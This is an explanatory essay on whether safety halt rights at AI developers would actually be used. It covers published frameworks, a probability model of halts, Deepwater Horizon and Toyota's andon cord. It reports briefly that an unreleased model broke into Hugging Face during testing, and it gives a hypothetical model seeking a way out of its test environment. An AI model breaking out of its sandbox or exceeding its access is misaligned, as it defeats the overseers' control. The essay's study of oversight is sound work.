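# Evidence That an AI Developer's Halt Right Would Actually Be Used

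## Who can stop work at an AI developer today

A halt is a stop or suspension, on safety grounds, of a training run, an internal use or a release of an AI model. A halt right is the recognised authority of a person or body inside an AI developer to order one. Leading developers publish policies on what they will do about dangerous models, and in 2026 some of them did stop work. Regulators, investors, customers and the public can read the policies and announcements, but they can't see what happens when one person wants to stop and another wants to carry on, so they have trouble telling whether people would use a halt right. The AI safety researcher Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, asked the rest of the world to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is hard to apply to halt rights, and it helps to know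 first what work can be stopped and who can stop it.

### What there is to stop

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computation adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, so a stopped run can usually resume from a recent copy. The main loss from a halt is time. The model arrives later, and expensive chips stand idle unless someone can move other work onto them.

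A model can be dangerous well before it reaches the public. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has since paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, lets runs continue but adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored work needs.

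Internal use means that a developer's own staff use a model, often to write code or run experiments for the next model, before or without a public release. Halting internal use takes away a tool the staff have come to depend on and slows the research they were using it for. Because customers don't notice, this is the kind of halt outsiders are least likely to hear about.

A developer releases a model by giving outsiders access through an app, an interface for programmers, or a public download of the numbers that make up the model. Holding a release back costs revenue and may let a rival get ahead. Withdrawing a model after release breaks products that customers have built on it, and nobody can recall the numbers once they are published. Investors do not always treat a delay as a loss, though. Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 on the news that it was delaying its next model, as Nolan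 reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

### Stop-work authority and the halt right

A halt right resembles an older practice called stop-work authority. Many companies in oil, gas, chemicals and construction let anyone on a site stop a job that looks unsafe, without first getting a supervisor's agreement or proving that an accident was coming. The job resumes once someone has checked the hazard and dealt with it. The employer promises not to punish a worker who stopped a job in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

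The holder of a halt right at an AI developer might be a single engineer, a safety officer, a committee or the board. An invocation is one use of the right, whether or not the work then stops. An override is a decision by someone senior to continue or restart the work despite an invocation. For example, an engineer who holds a halt right makes an invocation by ordering a training run to stop after seeing the model look for a way out of its test environment. If a vice-president restarts the run an hour later, before anyone has worked out what happened, that is an override. An engineer with no halt right who sends a worried message to a safety committee has not made an invocation.

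### Who decides under the current frameworks

Decisions to stop work fall under a developer's safety framework. The framework is the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards those dangers require, and who decides.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed on the company's policy page as updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors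 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to elect some of its directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve a Risk Report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment. Read literally, this is close to a personal halt right, because the officer can withhold approval that the company needs. But the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, who runs the company that employs the officer. It is therefore unclear from the text whether the officer alone could stop a training run.

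Anthropic does not tie its Risk Reports to each release. When it finds that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. Staff may be using the model during that time, and the publication rule does not require them to stop.

At OpenAI, the people who assess the risk are further from the decision. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards before each covered deployment and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the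 group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, described its role as overseeing risk management.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise leadership but has no halt right. If leadership releases a model against the group's advice, that doesn't count as an override, because nobody invoked a halt right. OpenAI could therefore truthfully tell an outsider that it had no overrides in a year when leadership rejected the group's advice several times.

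OpenAI has a firmer rule in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet Californian and European law. Under this rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment, so the rule's strictness depends on how the chief executive interprets "acceptable", subject to the board.

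Some of this may soon change. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because, as Constantin reported, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. By early December no finished rewrite appeared to be public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, still applied the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability to the company's Astra model and concluded that Astra had met it. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

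The people involved in a decision to halt work at OpenAI have also been changing. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. If so, the person responsible for safety is also responsible for the research that a halt would interrupt. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

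Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, company committees such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google has since revised the framework, so the committees' names and duties may have changed.

None of the three companies appears to give ordinary staff a halt right in its published framework. Employees have a right to complain instead. At Anthropic they can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they choose, to a choice of recipients that includes at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's line of command. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation, and it updates the board on such reports every quarter. At least 200 employees also receive the full, unredacted Risk Report.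 OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations and request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. These channels may well lead to a halt, but someone else has to order it, and the work can continue during the investigation.

Either company could have an unpublished rule that goes further. Engineers who operate training runs can presumably stop one with a command, as the operators of any large computer system can. But an engineer who did so on safety grounds without recognised authority would be relying on the goodwill of whoever wanted the run to continue.

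### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Until early 2026, Anthropic's framework included a promise that the company would stop itself, which looked from outside like a substitute for a halt right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed in the original version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

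Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite released on 24 February 2026. It argued, and repeats in the current version, that developers face a collective action problem because the total risk from AI depends on what all of them do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic therefore now separates the steps it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. It added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

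Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

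Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case between these, where it is in a close race with at least one careless rival. Critics can fairly reply that this is where a promise would matter most, because a company has the strongest motive to continue when a rival is close behind. The commitment therefore lapses under the pressure it was meant to resist. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. A procedural check remains, which requires the board and the Trust to approve Anthropic's case for continuing if that case rests largely on the risk that others create.

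Anthropic may still be right to withdraw its promise, since a pause by one company could achieve little, and a company that doubts it would keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it. But the episode is less reassuring as evidence about future halts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions under the policy and also propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic amended the policy before its promise was tested, and any outsider who relies on a developer's written promise to pause has to allow for the chance that the developer will do the same.

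After readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) stated in an April note on version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, which it described as a clarification. The current text adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither of its promises to delay applies. In November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, though he called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

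Every company is already free to pause, so saying so tells outsiders little about what the company will do. Amodei's sentence contains an actual promise, but it depends on a belief, which in practice means the belief of the people who run the company. An engineer who alone had reached that conclusion could use a reporting channel and argue the case. With a halt right, the same engineer could stop the work first and argue afterwards, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to override the halt and answer for doing so.

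The promise and the right also need different evidence. A company shows that it keeps a promise to pause by pausing when the promise's condition is met. The evidence for a halt right is a case where someone below the company's top leadership stopped work that the leadership wanted to continue, and the work stayed stopped until someone had dealt with the danger. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay of November 2026 and may extend it. This is some evidence that the company is willing to slow down, but it doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic could have imposed the delay on Amodei.

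## What makes a right to stop work real

Nobody imposed the November delay on Anthropic's chief executive, so whether anyone there could have is a hypothetical question. A halt right is real if people would use it and obey it when the time came. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Brittleness is another example, since a glass is brittle if it would break on hitting the floor, even if it never falls.

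A warranted occasion is a situation where the developer's own rules, or a reasonable reading of the hazard, call for a halt. A halt right is real if, on most warranted occasions, someone would notice the danger and invoke the right, and the work would stop until someone had answered the concern. A nominal right exists in writing but would fail on most warranted occasions, because nobody would use it or nobody would obey it.

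How well a halt right appears to work depends on which occasions count as warranting a halt. US offshore rules let workers stop a job when there is an imminent risk or danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, criticised that test in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Offshore operators rely on several barriers so that one can fail without a disaster, and the board argued that the loss of a critical barrier should justify a stop even when no disaster is imminent. An AI developer that treated only imminent catastrophe as grounds for a halt would count very few occasions as warranted, and could truthfully report that it had handled them all well. Calling an occasion warranted merely because things ended badly would be just as misleading, since people can act only on what they could have known at the time.

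### The four links

Four things have to happen in order, so the probability of a successful halt is a product:

P(halt that holds) = P(notice) × P(invoke | notice) × P(stop | invoke) × P(hold | stop)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(invoke | notice), for example, is the probability that someone invokes the right given that they have noticed the danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a typical occasion when work should stop, there is a 60% chance that someone with the right to stop it notices the danger. If they notice, there is a 50% chance that they invoke the right. If they invoke it, there is a 90% chance that the work stops, and if it stops, an 80% chance that it stays stopped until someone has answered the concern. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Although each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, the right would be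 nominal, because the work would carry on or restart too early on almost four occasions in five.

Strengthening one link leaves the others unchanged. If engineers built a perfect stop button and raised the 0.9 to 1, the product would rise from 0.22 to 0.24. Better protection against retaliation might raise the chance that someone invokes the right from 0.5 to 0.9, but the product would still be only 0.39. The product can never be higher than the probability of the weakest link. If all four links were equally strong, each would need a probability of about 0.84 to give an even chance of a halt that holds.

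Giving the right to more people helps less than one might expect, because colleagues look at the same screens and watch each other for cues. In the example, one person has a 0.3 chance of both noticing a problem and invoking the right (0.6 × 0.5). If three people acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. If each waits for the others, the chance is not much better than 0.3. The National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018) reports on a workshop where Michael Fry, who runs a subsea engineering company, described his first day offshore. There was an incident, and Fry did nothing because everyone else was standing around and he assumed this was normal.

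Different kinds of evidence bear on different links:

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone with the right recognises the danger | Halt drills with a planted hazard; investigations of past incidents |
| Invoking | That person orders a halt | Counts of invocations; staff testimony and surveys; unannounced drills |
| Stopping | Those running the work obey | Timed drills; system logs; disclosed halts |
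| Holding | The work stays stopped until someone has answered the concern | Records of overrides and restarts; outside reviews; disclosed halts |

An attestation is a signed statement by a board or officer that some fact about the company is true. It can be evidence about any of the four links, but it is only as reliable as the records that support it.

Accident investigators have seen the right to stop work fail at different stages. After a fatal explosion in 2012 on a platform operated by Black Elk, the US offshore regulator found that contractors had not invoked the right because they feared losing their jobs. Workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California had told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which also recounts the Black Elk case, that they felt pressure not to stop work because of the cost.

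The board also warned that, to save time and money, managers could restart a stopped job before anyone had dealt with the hazard. On a US offshore facility, a person with "Ultimate Work Authority" decides when a stopped job may resume, and management chooses that person. British and Norwegian law can leave that decision to a public authority instead.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Written authority, awareness of that authority, the technical ability to stop the work, and freedom to speak are all useful, but people easily mistake them for a real halt right. Written authority gives workers something to point to when a manager objects, though they have to know about it before they can use it. An engineer with the technical ability to stop a training run can do so, but someone else may restart it ten minutes later. Freedom to speak lets workers raise concerns with whoever makes the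 decision, but a company can allow plenty of it and still never stop anything.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project and may prefer different ones. Each tries to find out what the available projects would bring. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

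If the superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. A subordinate who is informed 80% of the time gets his way 60% of the time if the superior is informed 25% of the time, but only 20% of the time if she is informed 75% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no halt right, but it would have real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, if the company's leaders always followed its advice because they had no time to question it. If a chief executive may override a halt right, the chief executive keeps formal authority, and the holder of the right has real authority only while the chief executive chooses not to interfere.

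The model also gives a reason to expect interference when the stakes are high. The superior decides how much effort to put into becoming informed, and her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's choice, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. She keeps investigating until the gain from a little more knowledge equals its cost, which happens when (1 − αe)·B = g′(E). The marginal cost g′(E) rises with E, so a larger B means a larger E. The more the decision matters to her, the more closely she looks into it and the less often the subordinate gets his way. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior who deals with the same subordinate repeatedly can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

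Their model is about choosing profitable projects, so it applies to halts only by analogy. If the analogy holds, managers who always accept halts that cost the company little may still override one that costs it a lot. Urgency makes an override less likely, because a superior with no time to investigate tends to go along with the subordinate. An emergency halt might therefore meet no resistance at first but a great deal a week later, once executives have had time to study the case for restarting. The records would then show that staff can stop work, even though they have little power to keep it stopped.

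### How much a piece of evidence should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the halt right is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the right is nominal. Multiplying the old odds that the right is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

An outsider thinks there is a one in four chance that a developer's halt right is real, which is odds of 1 to 3, and the developer then publishes the policy that grants it. A nominal right exists in writing by definition, and a real one nearly always does too, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay the same. Posters and training records don't change the odds either, because a company with a nominal right would produce them just as readily. Stan Kaczmarek, an official at the US offshore regulator, wrote to the National Academies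 workshop that audits sometimes find job safety forms with signatures missing. Complete forms do little to show that anyone would stop a job, though missing signatures are a bad sign.

Suppose instead that the developer can document a case in which a junior engineer stopped a training run that executives wanted, and the run stayed stopped for three weeks while people dealt with the danger. Perhaps 30% of developers with a real right could produce such a case, compared with 3% of those with a nominal one. The ratio is then 10, the odds become 10 to 3, and the outsider should be about 77% confident that the right is real. These percentages are guesses, as they nearly always will be in practice, but a ratio of 10 is far enough from 1 that rough guesses are still useful.

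Costly evidence tends to have a higher ratio because a company that would not halt when it mattered is also unlikely to pay for three idle weeks just to appear willing. David Walker, a safety manager at the oil services company Halliburton, told the National Academies workshop that he had worked with four organisations that celebrated stops costing them millions of dollars. He did not name them, so his remark is weaker evidence than records of those stops would be. An outsider should ask for such records.

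A person who orders a stop can also suffer for it. The National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018) reports a story from Chris Connor, an offshore rig manager. He and a company vice president were walking past a roustabout (a rig's general labourer), who called a time-out and asked why they weren't wearing gloves. Few workers would do that if they thought the policy was for show, so the story is some evidence that workers on that rig were willing to invoke their right to stop work. But the stop cost the company nothing, and the hazard was minor. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) points out that large accidents mostly have causes unrelated to those that occupational safety programmes target, so a crew that is strict about gloves can still miss a failing well.

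An outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent both when the right is real and when it is nominal. If three employees who have never compared notes each describe a different halt, and each account has a ratio of 3, the accounts have a combined ratio of 27. Three newspaper articles about the same employee have a combined ratio of only 3.

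### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, was finishing BP's exploratory Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas came up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf over the next 87 days.

Everyone on board the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work. BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which cemented the well, each had a stop-work policy, and Transocean's required every employee "to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring". All the witnesses at hearings held by BOEMRE, the US offshore regulator at the time, said they knew about this authority. Nobody used it on the day of the blowout, according to BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011).

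The crew had good reason to use it. That day they tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would keep oil and gas out. They found a difference in pressure between two pipes, which should have warned them that the cement or the test had failed. They discussed it, ran a second test, and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m. they decided that the well had passed. Oil and gas then began to flow in, and the crew missed several more signs of it until 9:42, seven minutes before the first explosion. BOEMRE listed the failure to stop work among the contributing causes. In *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, Bromwich (2011), BOEMRE's former director, told Congress that the investigators had identified a number of reasons the crew could have stopped.

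But BOEMRE also found no evidence that anyone on board had identified a risk that would justify shutting down. It wrote that it had no evidence that the crew knew of the multiple anomalies of the last two days, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the crew discussing the pressure reading. Most likely, the crew saw the anomaly but did not understand that it was dangerous, which would mean the failure was in recognizing the risk.

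There had been signs that the crew struggled to notice hazards. On 8 March the same crew had taken about 30 minutes to detect an earlier flow into the well. That month a Transocean rig manager told BP in an email that the rig's managers had already tried everything they could think of to get workers to recognise hazards for themselves, "with little success". BP also had not told Transocean's crew about several of its decisions that made the well riskier.

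Transocean had also asked the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register to study its safety culture that spring. Lloyd's visited Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the blowout, and found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", according to *Changing Business as Usual*, by the national commission that investigated the spill. In the Lloyd's report, as quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on them if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig".

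But about 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Lloyd's also warned that Transocean's front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards they faced when they very likely did not.

An outsider judging stop-work authority on the rig would probably have worried most about the 46%. That figure relates only loosely to whether workers would use the authority, because they were describing other people's fears, and those fears were about reporting a hazard rather than stopping a job. The warning about hazards relates to whether workers would notice a danger, and it was much closer to what went wrong on 20 April. The phrase about the rig's immediate control also deserved attention, since BP's staff on shore made many of the decisions that put the well at risk.

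The survey can easily be mistaken for several pieces of evidence, because BOEMRE, the national commission, *Government Executive* and *Energy Voice*, which relayed a *New York Times* report, all quote the same Lloyd's survey of Transocean. The commission says 46% of Deepwater Horizon workers mentioned fear of reprisals, while *Energy Voice* says about 54%. The two figures add up to 100, so one may be the share who did not mention it. The commission's figure is safer to use because it comes directly from the survey report. The survey team spoke to perhaps 40 workers on the rig, according to a summary of the *Times* coverage by the law firm Parker Waichman.

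Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar problem when it inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009. It described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to a leaked copy of its findings reported in SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. Different inspectors had looked at different rigs, so this finding should have its own likelihood ratio, at least on whether Transocean's workers felt free to act.

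### How often workers step in

In 2010, the RAD Group, a consultancy that trains oil and gas companies, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. The employees reported intervening in 39% of the unsafe operations they saw, and 20.7% of those interventions failed to stop the unsafe action, according to the group's *Study Results for Stop Work Authority* (2011). By these figures, workers stopped about 31% of the unsafe operations they noticed (0.39 × 0.793). Nearly all the employees said their workplace had a stop-work policy, according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, so the existence of a policy is weak evidence that workers will use it.

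The 0.31 figure covers invoking and stopping together, which the worked example assumed to be 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9). Using 0.31 instead lowers the chance of a halt that holds from 0.22 to about 0.15. But RAD sells training in how to intervene, which is also the remedy it recommended. The answers also depend on what workers remembered and were willing to admit. Many of the hazards were presumably small, such as a colleague working carelessly, and the rate for a danger like Macondo could be higher or lower.

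RAD has given conflicting explanations of why people in the survey kept quiet. In its 2011 release, it cited fear of an angry or defensive reaction and a belief that speaking up would make no difference, and it explicitly ruled out pressure from the company. RAD's training director later told Safety+Health that workers feared retribution. The magazine also reported that more than 60% of workers said they would not speak up, but the original finding was that workers let 61% of hazards pass, not that 61% of workers never intervene. The difference matters because if everyone on a site intervenes now and then, someone is likely to object to a serious danger that many people can see, whereas if most people never intervene, an objection depends on who happens to be there.

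The results of surveys of intentions depend heavily on the question. Seafarers who answered the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Results of the survey on maritime safety* gave an average score above 4 out of 5 to the statement that they stop work if they think it might be dangerous to continue. Maritime Professional's *Crew Engagement and Culture Key to Workboat Safety* (2015) describes a study, commissioned by the software company Helm Operations, in which about half of offshore support crews were willing to compromise safety rather than say no to clients or senior managers. That study drew on feedback from only about 50 people, but it asked about refusing someone powerful, which is what a halt right is for. A sailor who only ever stops small jobs that nobody else cares about could truthfully agree with the Norwegian statement.

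Watching people work avoids some of these problems. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork in which a researcher rode along with six repair crews at a water utility. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it to a crew with better equipment or more people. The workers didn't think of these as safety decisions and didn't have to justify them. They said colleagues took them seriously when they felt unsafe. The researcher saw only one job stop because of a checklist requirement, when a leak turned out to be inside a rail corridor and the crew needed a rail observer.

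Stopping was easy at the utility because another crew could usually finish the job. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the workers carried on. An AI developer that halts its largest training run has no one else to finish it, so its situation may be closer to the urgent jobs, where Havinga and colleagues found workers much less willing to stop.

### If nobody saw the danger

One fair objection is that the stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon was real, and that the failure was in the crew's ability to read a well. If nobody recognised the danger, nobody decided against using the authority, and the crew might have stopped at once had they understood the test.

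This is partly a disagreement about which probability matters. To judge whether workers are free to act, we can leave out noticing and multiply the other three links, which in the worked example gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Whether the authority would prevent a disaster depends on the full product of 0.22, because a danger that nobody recognises does just as much harm. Both numbers are useful, since better monitoring would raise only the second, while protection from retaliation would raise both.

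Noticing, however, depends partly on the other links. People who would lose out from a stop have a reason to accept an innocent explanation. Macondo was more than $58 million over budget, according to Bromwich, and Transocean based 60% of its rig workers' bonuses on cost-related measures and 20% on safety. This doesn't prove that money influenced how the crew read the test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says that where a stop-work programme is badly designed or poorly supported, workers may try not to look at certain activities, so that nobody can blame them for failing to stop one. And in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him makes less effort to become informed, because he has less to gain from it. Repeatedly overriding stops could therefore weaken noticing too.

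The objection does undermine a common use of Macondo, as proof that workers don't dare to stop a job. If the crew saw no danger, they would have carried on whether or not they were afraid to stop the job, so their silence is almost no evidence of whether workers dare to use the right. The explosion at Black Elk is better evidence, because the regulator there traced the contractors' silence to fear for their jobs.

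## What published counts of halts can show

Developers could settle some doubts about their halt rights by publishing how often staff stop work, but an outsider can't tell from the number alone how significant the halts were. If a developer reports that staff halted work 12 times last year, all 12 halts might be engineers pausing their own small experiments for an afternoon, or one might be a month-long stop to the largest training run against the chief executive's wishes.

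### What a count has to include

A developer should publish the number of times staff invoked the right as well as the number of halts. A count of 12 halts doesn't show whether the people running the work obeyed every order to stop or only 12 out of 30. The developer should also report the rank of whoever invoked the right, what stopped and for how long, because a disruptive halt ordered by someone junior is stronger evidence than a minor one or one ordered by the chief executive. Outsiders also need to know how many invocations someone senior overrode, and how soon.

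The hardest number to supply is how many times a halt was warranted, including the times nobody acted. Suppose a halt was warranted ten times in a year at one developer. Staff invoked the right on four of those occasions, work stopped on three, and on two it stayed stopped until someone had dealt with the danger. The right worked on two occasions in ten, so it looks nominal. At another developer, a halt was warranted five times and staff invoked the right successfully on four of them, so it worked 80% of the time. If both developers published only their number of invocations, both would report four.

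False alarms need to be counted separately from warranted halts. If staff at the first developer had also stopped work six times when there was no real danger, it would have had ten invocations and ten warranted occasions, which looks like a perfect record even though staff let six dangers pass. Some false alarms are a good sign, because people who stop work only when they are certain will sometimes stop it too late. A developer that reports no false alarms may have staff who wait too long.

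### Why zero is ambiguous

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind much of Toyota's production system, thought that a factory line that never stops must be either superb or terrible, according to the training company Gemba Academy. Similarly, an AI developer that reports no halts may have had no dangerous situations, or it may have carried on through several.

How much zero should count depends on how many warranted occasions an outsider expected. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none when the expected number is m is e⁻ᵐ. Suppose that staff with a real halt right use it successfully on 80% of warranted occasions, and staff with a nominal one on 5%. If there are six warranted occasions in a typical year, the expected number of halts is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 with a real right and 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 with a nominal one. The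 chances of no halts are then

P(0 | real) = e^(−4.8) ≈ 0.008

P(0 | nominal) = e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

A count of zero halts is about 90 times more probable if the right is nominal than if it is real. An outsider who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the right is real at about 1%.

If warranted occasions come only once in five years, an average of 0.2 a year, the chance of a year with no halts is 85% with a real right and 99% with a nominal one. A year without halts should therefore lower the same outsider's confidence that the right is real only from 50% to 46%.

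The same method works for counts above zero. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each count. A ratio above 1 favours a real right, and a ratio below 1 favours a nominal one.

| Warranted occasions expected | No halts | One halt | Two halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 14 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

One halt is strong evidence for a real right if occasions to use it are rare, but it is evidence against one if there were about six occasions, because a real right would probably have produced more halts. The 220 in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who expected 0.2 occasions and then saw two halts should mostly conclude that the estimate was too low.

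An outsider often won't know which row applies. Someone who thinks 6 and 0.2 are equally likely has to average over both, which gives a 43% chance of no halts if the right is real and 87% if it is nominal. The ratio against a real right then falls from 90 to about 2. Readers are in roughly this position when a developer reports zero halts without giving the number of occasions.

The 80% and 5% are also guesses. If a real right works on 60% of occasions and a nominal one on 20%, zero halts when six occasions were expected favors a nominal right over a real one by 11 to 1 instead of 90 to 1, which is still substantial evidence. When only 0.2 occasions were expected, zero halts is almost no evidence under either set of guesses.

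### Toyota's andon cord

The best-known count of this kind comes from car factories. Toyota assembly workers who spot a problem pull an overhead cord, called the andon cord. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC article, reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week, which the article attributed to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

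Schifferes gave no source for either number. The consultant Mark Graban has repeated the comparison on Lean Blog since 2007, but his figures come from the same BBC article. Gemba Academy, drawing on Toyota's virtual tour, reports 5,000 pulls a day at the Kentucky plant when it was building 2,000 vehicles a day. That would be 25,000 pulls over a five-day week, more than 12 times the BBC's number. The two figures may come from different years or cover different parts of the plant.

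Thousands of interruptions can be a sign of health, because any car plant has a steady supply of small faults, such as the badly fitted seatbelt that a Georgetown worker pulled the cord for in the BBC article. If Ford's workers were as willing to pull the cord as Toyota's, their plant must have had about a thousandth as many problems, and as Graban points out in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), nobody believes that. The comparison therefore doesn't require an exact count of problems, because everyone knows there were many. It would still hold if Toyota's figure were wrong by a factor of ten. It depends much more on Ford's figure of two pulls a week, for which the BBC article seems to be the only source.

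The line also does not stop as soon as a worker pulls the cord. An alarm sounds, a yellow light comes on, and the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds away. If a team leader fixes the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most problems end this way, according to Lean Blog. When the line does stop, usually only one segment of it does, and small stocks of part-built cars keep the next segment going for a few minutes. The 2,000 pulls are therefore mostly calls for help, and the number of stops must be much smaller. Similarly, if an AI developer reported thousands of safety flags, outsiders would still need to know how many of them stopped any work.

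Mistrust may not fully explain the count at Dearborn either. Jeff Liker, who has written about Toyota's methods, told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and that the team leader job might be cut if it didn't prove its worth. Workers who expect nobody to come have little reason to pull a cord, whether or not they fear their managers. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the count alone can't distinguish between them.

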